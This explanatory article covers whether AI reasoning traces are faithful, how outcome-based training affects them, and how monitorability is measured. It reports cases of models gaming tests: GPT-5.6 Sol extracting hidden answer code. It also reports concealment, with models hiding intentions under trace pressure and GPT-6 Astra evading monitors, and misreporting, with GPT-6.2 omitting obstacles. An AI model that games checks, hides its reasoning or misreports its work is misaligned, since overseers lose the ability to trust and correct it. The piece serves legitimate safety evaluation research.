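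Even the moderate scores need a caveat, because some depend on reading a measure in reverse. The benchmark's main measure removes each step in turn and records how much the probability of the answer changes. A larger change is supposed to mean a more faithful trace. On correct answers, this measure scored only 0.33, so it usually ranked the traces the wrong way round. It reaches 0.67 only if one treats sensitivity to removed steps as a sign of unfaithfulness. A second measure also worked only in reverse, and the third largely reflected the length of the trace.

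Angdembay and colleagues think this happens because a model that has solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while a model that has written an argument to fit a given answer may need every part of the argument to reach it. If they are right, removing a step measures how much the answer depends on the text, which may have little to do with whether the text accurately describes how the model reached the answer.

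Human labels are a doubtful standard, though, because reading what the model wrote can't establish what it relied on. The annotators also probably knew which answers were wrong, which may have made them more suspicious. When step removal and the labels disagree, either could be wrong.

The researchers found the same reversal in their hint experiment, where the labels came from the models' behaviour instead of from readers. But the traces labeled genuine in that experiment all came from problems the model could solve unaided, so one would expect removing a step to matter less. The other set of labels is also weaker because the models solved 59% of the hint problems on another try.

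Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure faithfulness without annotators' labels, by comparing the steps a trace presents as support with the steps the model depends on. Suppose step 5 of a solution to question q follows from steps 2 and 4. If steps 1 and 3 still help to predict what the model writes in step 5, it depends on something the argument doesn't present as a reason. The amount is

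I(A₅; A₁, A₃ | q, A₂, A₄),

where each A is a step. The researchers add up these amounts over all the steps and the answer, then divide by the total information the model draws from earlier steps. The result is the unfaithful share.

On mathematics problems and questions that combine several facts, the model's predictions were consistently more uncertain for answers with a larger unfaithful share. The link between that share and correctness was weak or inconsistent. Liu and colleagues measure dependence between steps, whereas the annotators in FaithCoT-Bench judged whole explanations, so these results don't contradict the benchmark's 45% and 14%. However, the concentration of unfaithful traces among wrong answers may not hold under other definitions of faithfulness.

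### Can the trace predict the next answer?

Someone who simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the sixes should, if that is really their method, simplify 16/65 to 1/5. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) automates this kind of test. A program extracts the arithmetic steps from a trace, changes one number in the question, and calculates the answer those steps would now give. The model then answers the changed question. If its answer matches the prediction, the test supports the trace. Otherwise, the test refutes it.

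In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and then 4, and multiplied the remaining 41 by 2 to get $82. Its arithmetic was right but its plan was wrong, since Janet sells nine eggs for $18. If the price rises to $5, the same steps give 5 × 41 = $205. The model answered $450, so the test refuted the written steps as an account of how it reached its answers.

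Hegde ran the probe on Llama-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, using school word problems. The probe classified 847 traces, 268 of which ended in a correct answer.

| Verdict | Correct original answer | Wrong original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 146 | 95 |
| Refuted | 122 | 484 |

The probe supported 54.5% of the traces with correct answers and 16.4% of those with wrong ones. The ratio of these figures, the likelihood ratio, is 3.32. A supporting verdict multiplies the odds of a correct answer by that amount, raising the probability from 31.6% to 60.6%. A refutation is weaker evidence and multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by only 1.84, because the probe also refuted 45.5% of the traces with correct answers.

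Refutations are weak evidence partly because the model got only 28.6% of the changed questions right. It can describe a sound method, make a mistake when it uses that method again, and so fail to match the prediction. In the problem about the ducks, the right answer at the new price was $45, so the model's answer of $450 may be another mistake and not a sign that it had used a different method. Hegde expects a stronger model to produce fewer false refutations but hasn't tested one.

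Both ratios concern whether the original answer was correct, not the odds that the trace is causally faithful. A faithful trace can still lead to a wrong answer. If a model uses the same wrong plan on the changed question, the probe will support its trace. Hegde counts this as a miss because the answer is wrong, but the probe may be right about faithfulness, since the trace accurately describes the bad method the model keeps using.

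The probe can't distinguish between methods that always give the same result, so it wouldn't detect a false explanation such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which described carrying the 1.

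## Does training on correct answers produce faithful traces?

Developers train reasoning models largely by letting them attempt problems and rewarding the attempts whose final answers pass a check. This is called outcome-based training, or reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program does the checking. The program may compare a number with an answer key or run tests on code, but it doesn't evaluate the trace.

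In a common version of this training, the model attempts each problem several times, and attempts with an above-average reward are made more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four of eight attempts at Jo's reading problem end in the right answer, 4 hours. Three of these have sound working, but in the other the model writes a wrong equation and then jumps to 4. Each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the average is 0.5 and all four correct attempts are 0.5 above it. Training therefore reinforces the attempt with the jump exactly as much as each attempt with sound working.

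Over many problems, rewarding correct answers favours sound methods over lucky ones, because a method that works on one problem by coincidence usually fails on the next. But it doesn't favour sound methods over shortcuts that keep working, such as recalling answers. And if a model can find the answer without its written steps, it earns the same reward whether those steps are true, invented or missing.

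### Measuring whether a trace is used and whether it is enough

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, followed two properties of traces through RLVR. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut the trace after each token, make the model answer at once, and record the probability of the answer it originally gave. If p_k is that probability after the first k of T tokens, then

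CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)].

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two probabilities p and q of the same answer,

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2,

where H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p. H is 1 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.47 for either 0.1 or 0.9, so JS(0.1, 0.9) is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The table gives the CIR of three invented traces, each four tokens long.

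| Probability of the answer after each token | Divergence from the final probability | CIR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.53, 0.53, 0.53, 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.53, 0, 0, 0 | 0.13 |

In the first case, the answer was fixed by the first token, and the rest of the trace made no difference. In the second, the answer became likely only at the end. The third case shows a weakness of CIR, which will be low if a model finds the answer early and spends the rest of its trace checking it, even though the early steps decided the answer. The published formula doesn't specify a unit, and with natural logarithms instead of bits, the second trace would score 0.28.

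Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the trace is complete enough for someone else to follow. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears word for word in the trace. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then follows the remaining steps twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if it reaches the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't. The trace "120 pages are left and Jo reads 30 an hour, so divide" would pass because it includes the numbers needed for the calculation. If the trace were only "Divide the pages left by the reading speed", it would fail because those numbers appear only in the question.

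Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because a trace can pass without containing every necessary step. Neither measure requires the steps to be sound. A trace that counts the multiples of 3 or 5 and subtracts the overlap only once could score well on both and still give 47 instead of the correct 41.

### What happened on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can mark. They used 20,000 examples for each task. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17, though accuracy often improved. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

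These counts show that a rise in accuracy is poor evidence of a rise in either SR or CIR. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Among tasks with smaller gains, SR fell on 63%. Across all 40 tasks, the change in accuracy correlated moderately with the change in SR (0.57) but not significantly with the change in CIR (0.17). Scores fell on slightly fewer than half of the tasks, so these results don't show that RLVR generally harms traces.

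Low-scoring traces can contain little or no reasoning. On exercises that require a series of changes to a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its trace shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, the trace from Llama 3.2-3B, another small model in the study, was just the words "reasoning process here" by the end of training. The model had copied them from the instructions, where they marked the place for its reasoning.

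Many of these tasks may not need written reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained more copies of the model to answer directly, without a trace. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the copies that wrote traces were on average 5 points less accurate than the ones that answered directly, but on the other tasks they were 18 points more accurate. A low CIR therefore often correctly indicated that the model wrote a trace because its instructions required one and got its answer some other way. Someone who took that trace as an explanation of the answer would still be misled.

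RLVR can improve the trace when the model needs to write out its reasoning. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The trace improved here with an accuracy gain of only 45 points, so the 50-point line describes the 40 tasks and isn't a general threshold.

The models in this study are also very small and had no earlier training as reasoning models. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, took two 14-billion-parameter models that already wrote long traces and trained them further on correct answers alone. The models then acknowledged hints that had changed their answers about 2 percentage points less often. One, Qwen3-14B, also became less sensitive to cuts and planted errors in its trace on all four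 test sets. These changes are small but go in the same direction.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), by contrast, found that RLVR can raise monitorability, the usefulness of a trace for catching bad behaviour, without rewarding it. However, training on very hard problems brought almost no gain, and longer traces during training could reduce monitorability. When writing the answer, more monitorable models often attended less to the trace and more to the prompt. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but this finding suggests that a trace can become more useful to a monitor without having more influence on the answer.

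### Adding a reward for the trace

One remedy, which requires a stronger model, is to train the model on good traces before RLVR begins. Yu and colleagues had o3-mini write solutions, as if teaching a student, for eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero. They trained the small model to imitate the steps but not the final answers. After RLVR, CIR was about 0.05 and SR was below 0.1 with no examples, compared with about 0.4 and 0.65 with 64 examples. Accuracy also improved, so the model may previously have failed to use its traces because it couldn't write useful ones.

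The researchers also tried adding CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Training on either measure generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same. On tasks where the model initially gave almost no correct answers, the extra reward didn't reliably help it find them.

A reward can instead target sound reasoning. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem. They trained a small model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against these schemes, and used its scores in place of the reward for a correct answer. Miracle steps, in which the right result appears without justification, fell from 175 cases to 50. Steps taken without checking that they were allowed fell from 232 to 113. Errors that happened not to affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers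 attribute to longer solutions with more opportunities for error.

Two other methods reward a trace for being useful to another model. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, present TraceLift, in which one model, the planner, writes the reasoning and a second, fixed model uses it to produce the answer. The planner's reward is

0.5 × (1 if the answer is correct) + 0.5 × (quality score) × (uplift).

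The quality score comes from a model trained to judge reasoning. The uplift is the fixed model's success rate with the trace minus its success rate without it. Suppose a trace has a quality score of 0.8, and the fixed model succeeds in two of three attempts with the trace and one of three without. The second term is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 1/3 ≈ 0.13. Even if a trace is well written, this term is zero when the trace doesn't help the fixed model and lowers the reward when it hurts.

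REMUL, a method from Sivakumaran and colleagues, cuts a model's trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and gives each piece to three other models, called listeners, which continue the reasoning to an answer. The reward is the number of times, out of nine, that a listener reaches the original model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. On its own, this reward made the models acknowledge hints more often but answer less accurately. When the researchers added a reward for correct answers, the two goals interfered with each other, and the models often did worse on both than before training. The researchers got a better balance by training for listener agreement first and then separately on the answers, excluding the traces from the second stage.

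In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) try to make the model depend more on its own steps. They replace one step with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and measure how far the log-probability of its original answer falls. They then train the model on continuations where the fall was large. On the word problems in GSM8K, the average fall for Mistral-7B was 1.16 after ordinary training on answers and 1.71 after LIFT. A fall of 1.16 makes the original answer about 3 times less likely, and a fall of 1.71 makes it about 5.5 times less likely.

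The next table compares each method with training on correct answers alone.

| Method | What training rewards or imitates | Accuracy compared with training on answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Example traces before RLVR | A stronger model's steps | Roughly 20 to 30 points higher on eight tasks, with enough examples |
| CIR or SR reward | Dependence on the trace, or its sufficiency for a verifier | About the same |
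| Rubric reward | Soundness under a marking scheme | 26 points higher on AIME2024, counting any correct answer in 1,024 attempts |
| TraceLift | Quality multiplied by help to a fixed model | 2.0 to 2.6 points higher on code, 0.8 to 4.5 on mathematics |
| REMUL, listeners only | Agreement with other models | 5 to 6 points lower |
| REMUL, with separate answer training | Agreement, then correct answers | 1.0 to 1.6 points lower |
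| LIFT | Sensitivity to a replaced step | Between 9 points lower and 7 points higher |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, tasks and ways of counting differ. For LIFT, Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but in their results Mistral-7B scored 41% on GSM8K after LIFT and 50% after ordinary training, with uncertainty ranges that don't overlap. The same model gained 7 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions.

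Researchers have also proposed rewarding the mutual information between the trace and the output, which measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. If a model answers "North" half the time and "South" half the time, and its trace always reveals which answer is coming, the mutual information is 1 bit. Researchers can calculate this without labeling any traces as faithful. But if the trace were "blue" before every "North" and "green" before every "South", the mutual information would also be 1 bit, and a reader who didn't know the code would learn nothing from the trace. Some mutual information is necessary for a monitor to work, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor can understand the trace.

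### Does the reward improve the trace or only the score?

As an upper limit for comparison, Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B directly on the hint test, rewarding it for acknowledging a hint that had changed its answer. Its acknowledgement rate, averaged over the four test sets, rose from 66% to 78%, but its accuracy fell by about 5 points. On all four sets, it also became less sensitive to cuts in its trace and to planted errors. The model apparently relied less on its written reasoning even though it mentioned hints more often. The test was scored by checking the trace for certain words, and a model can learn to write those words without changing anything else.

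The listener reward did better by this standard. Although it didn't involve hints, it raised the acknowledgement rate by about 4 points and generally increased sensitivity to cuts and errors. Improvement on a measure outside the reward is better evidence that the trace has changed. Some of these gains are very small, though. On FOLIO, a set of 202 logic questions, REMUL raised hint acknowledgement by 1.6 points, and the rate includes only questions where the hint changed the answer.

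TraceLift reports a similar result from rewarding traces that look good. When Han and colleagues removed the uplift from the reward and kept the quality score, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.6% on code, slightly worse than the 52.3% it averaged after training on results alone. With the full reward, it averaged 54.9%. TraceLift still doesn't test causal faithfulness in the usual sense, because the planner writes no answer of its own in the main experiment, and a trace can help a second model without reflecting how the first would have solved the problem.

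A model could raise its SR without explaining more by copying the question into the trace, so that the verifier has the question both times. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter version of SR that also removes paraphrases of the question, and the traces still improved. They had no equivalent check for CIR. A model could raise that score by padding most of the trace and putting the decisive step at the very end, as in the invented trace that scored 0.40. SR also rose under the CIR reward, which is some evidence that padding wasn't the only change, because padding wouldn't help a verifier.

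LIFT's score is harder to interpret. Swaroop and colleagues discard low-scoring continuations, in which the model had typically ignored the irrelevant fact or corrected itself. The model is therefore trained to follow bad steps. That makes it more sensitive to its trace, but someone who wants reliable answers would prefer it to correct the mistake. The researchers also add the correct answer to the end of some disrupted traces, which can pair faulty reasoning with an answer it doesn't support. In LIFT's favour, the models also became more sensitive to having their traces cut short in all nine combinations of model and test set, and that test involves no planted fact.

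The annotators' counts allow a rough comparison for the rubric reward. If the 859 correct answers they checked from the two versions of the model include the 403 from the version trained on answers alone, they judged 33% unsound in the rubric-trained version (152 of 456) and 38% in the other. A difference that small could be chance. The two groups also contain different problems, because the rubric-trained model solved more, and models tend to produce more unsound solutions to hard problems. The 71% fall in miracle steps could still be real, since other kinds of error increased. But Gemini wrote the marking schemes, scored the examples used to train the reward model and judged the final results. Mang and colleagues found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model, but the annotators' counts suggest a smaller improvement than Gemini's judgments do.

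Strong pressure on a trace can also teach a model to hide misbehaviour. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, reports that rewarding a model for traces that satisfy a monitor improved its behaviour at first, but with too much of this training the model kept cheating and stopped revealing its intentions. OpenAI therefore tries not to grade traces during reinforcement learning, but it later discovered that it had accidentally done so with several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability in them but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer largely agreed, writing that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would have caused about deploying those models.

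### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

The developers of the largest models publish few details of their training, so outsiders mostly see indirect measures. One is controllability, the share of traces in which a model follows an instruction about how to reason, such as to solve a genetics problem without writing the word "chromosome". A model that can't control its trace should be less able to disguise its reasoning. But low controllability doesn't make a trace faithful, because a model can leave out an influence without trying to.

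RLVR at first looked helpful on this measure. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, a 2026 study by OpenAI and university researchers found that RLVR reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI reported that none of the current leading models it tested scored above 15.4% on controllability.

OpenAI's next-generation model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, followed such instructions in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The rates for two earlier models were 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI told Astra that its trace was being monitored, the model sometimes wrote much less. At the highest reasoning settings, some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning.

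Inc. Russia reports that, in a study published in November 2026, OpenAI's researchers examined models from GPT-5 to Astra and found them increasingly able to solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. They attributed the loss of transparency partly to greater ability, but also to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation.

A model's architecture determines how much it can calculate before it has to write down a partial result. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (Understanding AI) reports that OpenAI recently changed its design to let models compute for longer before each token of the trace. This seems to make them more capable, but it also lets more of the work happen between tokens, and rewarding correct answers would not bring that work into the trace.

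OpenAI's researchers treat a model's control over its reasoning trace and its ability to solve problems without written steps as indirect signs of risk. In some of their tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading a monitor. Inc. Russia also describes an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a larger one with a short trace. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

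## What should an evaluation report besides accuracy?

Whether a trace is worth the extra computation depends on how people will use the answer. Someone who asks a model for two factors of 8,633 can confirm the answer by multiplying 89 by 97, so they don't need a trace. An analyst whose revenue figure will appear in audited accounts needs a valid trace whose steps the auditor can repeat. An engineer who wants to know why a model made a mistake needs evidence that the trace reflects what the model relied on, because otherwise she may correct a step that had nothing to do with the mistake.

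| Use | Property needed | What the evaluation should report |
|---|---|---|
| A one-off answer that is easy to check | Correctness | Accuracy |
| A figure in audited accounts | Correctness, with a valid and replayable trace | Share of answers that are correct and have such a trace |
| A worked solution for a student | Validity | Share of traces in which every step is sound |
| Debugging a model | Causal faithfulness | Effect of editing the trace on the answer |
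| Catching an agent that cheats | A trace that reveals cheating | How often an observer catches it, and how often the observer raises false alarms |

### Three levels of evidence

Nwadike and colleagues propose sorting claims about a model's reasoning by the evidence behind them. A Level 0 report gives only answer accuracy. It should still include the prompt format, the temperature, the number of attempts, the maximum length and any tools the model could use, since these can all affect the score. A Level 1 report adds the traces but doesn't test them. It can include their length or the number of tool calls, but it can't support the claim that the reasoning is correct.

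At Level 2, the evaluators check each step with a verifier. They should use a program where they can, and treat the verdicts of a model following a marking scheme as weaker evidence. Suppose that s_j of the T_j steps in trace j pass, and that there are N traces. The step validity rate (SVR) is the average share of steps that pass:

SVR = (s₁/T₁ + s₂/T₂ + … + s_N/T_N) / N.

The verified solution rate (VSR) is the share of traces in which every step passes:

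VSR = (number of traces with s_j = T_j) / N.

If one five-step trace is perfect and another contains one error, the SVR is 0.9 and the VSR is 0.5. Adding five trivial but true steps to the flawed trace would raise the SVR to 0.95 and leave the VSR at 0.5, although the reasoning would be no better.

A model may write a valid trace without using it to reach its answer, so Nwadike and colleagues also recommend reporting an intervention faithfulness rate. Evaluators edit steps that should affect the answer and record how often it changes as expected. Another test averages a model's accuracy across several length limits. It is meant to reward models that stop early on easy problems, but a model that had memorised every answer would get the highest score. A report should therefore give the accuracy at each limit as well as the average.

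The next table presents these recommendations as a form, filled in for an invented assistant that answers questions about a company's sales by querying a database. The row on correct answers with a failed step, equivalent to the CAIT rate, is an addition to the recommendations.

| Item | Entry for the sales assistant |
|---|---|
| Questions | 200 new questions from a generator, with data from the 30 September snapshot |
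| Settings | Exact model version and prompt on file, temperature 0, one attempt, up to 2,000 tokens, access to the database only |
| Level 0: correct answers | 164 of 200 (82%) |
| Level 1: traces | A plan, query and log for every answer, with six steps on average |
| Level 2: verifier | A program that compares each step with the schema and an expert's query |
| Step validity rate | 0.91 |
| Verified solution rate | 0.62 (124 of 200) |
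| Correct answers with a failed step | 46 of 164 (28%) |
| Intervention faithfulness rate | 0.71 (142 of 200 edits, four to each of 50 traces) |
| Accuracy at 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens | 35%, 60%, 79% and 82% (average 64%) |

A Level 0 report would give only the accuracy, 82%. It is more useful for an auditor to know that 118 of the 200 answers (59%) are correct and have a trace in which every step passed. At least one step failed in 76 of the traces, even though the SVR is 0.91.

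A typical edit in the intervention test might swap the revenue figures for North and South in a query's result, which should change the answer to South. In 29% of cases, the answer didn't change as expected. The assistant may have ignored the result, or it may have noticed something odd and run the query again, which would be good behaviour. The report should include some of these cases so readers can see which happened.

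Evaluators can fill in such a form without much work only if the benchmark comes with the necessary tools. Nwadike and colleagues ask the makers of reasoning benchmarks to release a generator of new problems, a checker and a fixed format for traces. They think a benchmark that can't support such checks should be presented as a test of task performance, not as strong evidence of reasoning.

### Can an observer tell what the model did?

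People who oversee a model often want to know something specific, such as whether it cheated. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model, which may read the trace, the actions or both. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a trace in French may contain everything relevant but won't help a monitor that can't read French. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word more broadly, for how well people can tell from all the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

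Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, score monitorability with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cheating runs that a monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of honest runs that it doesn't flag. Their product is g-mean². Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 runs, and the monitor flags 18 of those and 4 of the 80 honest ones. The TPR is 0.9, the TNR is 0.95 and g-mean² is 0.855. A monitor that flags every run scores 0, and one that flags half of the runs at random scores about 0.25.

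A more common measure, F1, combines the share of cheating runs caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Its value depends on how often the model cheats. With a TPR and TNR of 0.99, F1 is 0.99 if half the runs involve cheating, but only 0.66 if 1% do. G-mean² is 0.98 in both cases, so it allows a fairer comparison between models that cheat at different rates. But it doesn't show that half the alarms are false in the second case, which matters to whoever has to investigate them. A report should therefore also give the TPR, the TNR and the rate of cheating.

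To score a monitor, evaluators must know what the model did. Guan and colleagues use coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, so a model that passes the tests must have cheated. They also use mathematics and physics problems that experts believe can be solved only with certain theorems. For these, they test whether the monitor can find one of those theorems in the trace. These problems provide no clear negative cases, so the researchers set the true negative rate to 1. A monitor that always claimed to find a theorem would therefore get a perfect score, but they check separately that theirs rejects handmade bad examples.

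Other tests add a hint or some other influence to the prompt, and their scores need a correction because the model might have given the same answer anyway. Suppose the model chooses an option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with a hint pointing to that option. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the answers that match it, so a monitor gets the maximum true positive rate (TPR) if it reports an influence in at least 71% of those answers. The true share may be higher. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, the hint causes 94% of the matching answers. A monitor could miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused and still get the maximum TPR.

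### When an incomplete trace is enough

A trace can leave out something the model used and still be good enough for a monitor. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows this product can follow the rest. They argue that complete faithfulness is too strict a requirement for monitoring, and hard or impossible to measure.

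Their example works because the reader can supply the missing step. But an analyst who reads a one-sided argument for North can't work out that the model wrote it because of her manager's remark. Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader already knows and what she is trying to find out.

Monitorability also varies with the behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only the actions and final answers in almost every setting it covers. But in one test, they did very poorly at detecting whether a model's moral judgements were biased towards the user's side. They also missed some cases in which a model with broken tools claimed to have finished its task, a simple lie that probably doesn't need any written planning. A report should give a separate score for each behaviour,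 because an average over many tests would hide these weaknesses.

### Leading models are becoming harder to monitor

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called monitoring imperfect but promising, and warned that it might be fragile. That December, OpenAI found most leading models fairly monitorable. But in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, the safety report published with the model, as describing a "substantial decrease". OpenAI found that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading monitoring in some tests, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

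OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. It bases this on two indirect measures that it calls imperfect. The latest assessment comes from AISI, which tests leading models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2 December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

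Showing a monitor more of the trace doesn't always help. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulated security test in which AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it read only the action log, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of logs or explain the difference, so the result is weak evidence about monitoring in general, but it is a good reason to test a monitor both with and without the trace.

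Falling monitorability makes other safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A lower rate of detected misconduct could mean that a model behaves better or that it hides more of its misconduct. For the same reason, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly obvious, and said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misconduct.

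### How cheating changed a score

METR made that comment after trying to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon in June 2026. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this horizon is the estimated time a person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself can run.

Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task didn't allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model in the same setup, and its estimate for the model depended heavily on how it counted the cheating runs.

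| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A scorer that checked only whether the model passed each task would have reported 270 hours, about 24 times the lowest figure of 11.3 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs with detected cheating left several long tasks with no data, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Even 11.3 hours may be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect would have counted as success.

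Evaluators should define cheating in their report, explain how they looked for it, state how often they found it, and give the score under each way of counting it. They should also include the prompts, because METR believes the wording can affect how often a model cheats.

Monitorability scores can also depend on how the test questions are selected. In one of OpenAI's tests, the prompt says that the model won't be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose. As training went on, the monitor seemed to get worse at detecting deliberate failure. Guan and colleagues traced the drop to their choice of questions. They had kept every question on which the model appeared to fail more often with that prompt, including many where the difference was due to chance. They then used 60% of the samples to select questions and the rest to score the monitor. From about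 step 600 of training, too few questions remained to report a score, so the apparent drop wasn't evidence that the model had learned to hide its reasoning.

### The case against demanding traces everywhere

Checking traces costs money. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". For most purposes, a company could check a random sample instead. If 1% of a system's traces have a serious fault, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. That is enough to discover a recurring problem but not to stop one disastrous payment, so an agent that moves money may need a check before every transfer. A company can also save money by investigating only suspicious cases further. OpenAI found in preliminary tests that asking a model follow-up questions generally helped monitors, particularly when the original reasoning was short.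 The improvement was smaller when monitors received only the model's replies to those questions and not its reasoning about them.

Traces can also expose private data. The log of a revenue query may contain customers' names and payments, and the snapshot needed to replay it contains much more. The company can restrict access to both and publish only the pass rates. Guan and colleagues used patient records with the identifying details removed for one set of tests. When they released their tests, they left out some that relied on private or restricted data, so outsiders can't repeat those. Deletion requests are harder to handle, because if the company removes a customer's records from the snapshot, the saved query may no longer return the original figure. The company may have to choose between keeping personal data longer and losing the ability to replay old answers.

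A rule that every answer must have a trace could also produce traces that nobody checks. A model can fill in every field of an execution contract and still run the wrong query. Such traces would reach only Level 1 of Nwadike and colleagues' standard, so a rule could also require tests at Level 2 and a test of the checker. Guan and colleagues wrote examples in which a model mentions an influence and gives the matching answer, but for other reasons, and confirmed that their monitor rarely flagged them. An auditor could similarly add queries with known faults to a batch and report how many the checker caught. The agent's own summary cannot replace the log. According to the system card thezvi quotes, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting what they had done.

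Some companies hide their models' reasoning. Guan and colleagues had to leave the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and the Claude 4 series out of their comparison because outsiders could see only summaries. A customer who runs the model's queries on her own database can still check and replay them, but testing the chain of thought requires the provider's cooperation. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before METR published its findings. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat this kind of evaluation as robust formal oversight.

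Conditions on access can also affect an evaluation's results. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and that AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company measures monitorability during training and before deployment. The company has also promised to publish results in its system cards for as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. Other developers are not obliged to do the same. According to Fortune (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because other companies may adopt designs that make reasoning even harder to read.
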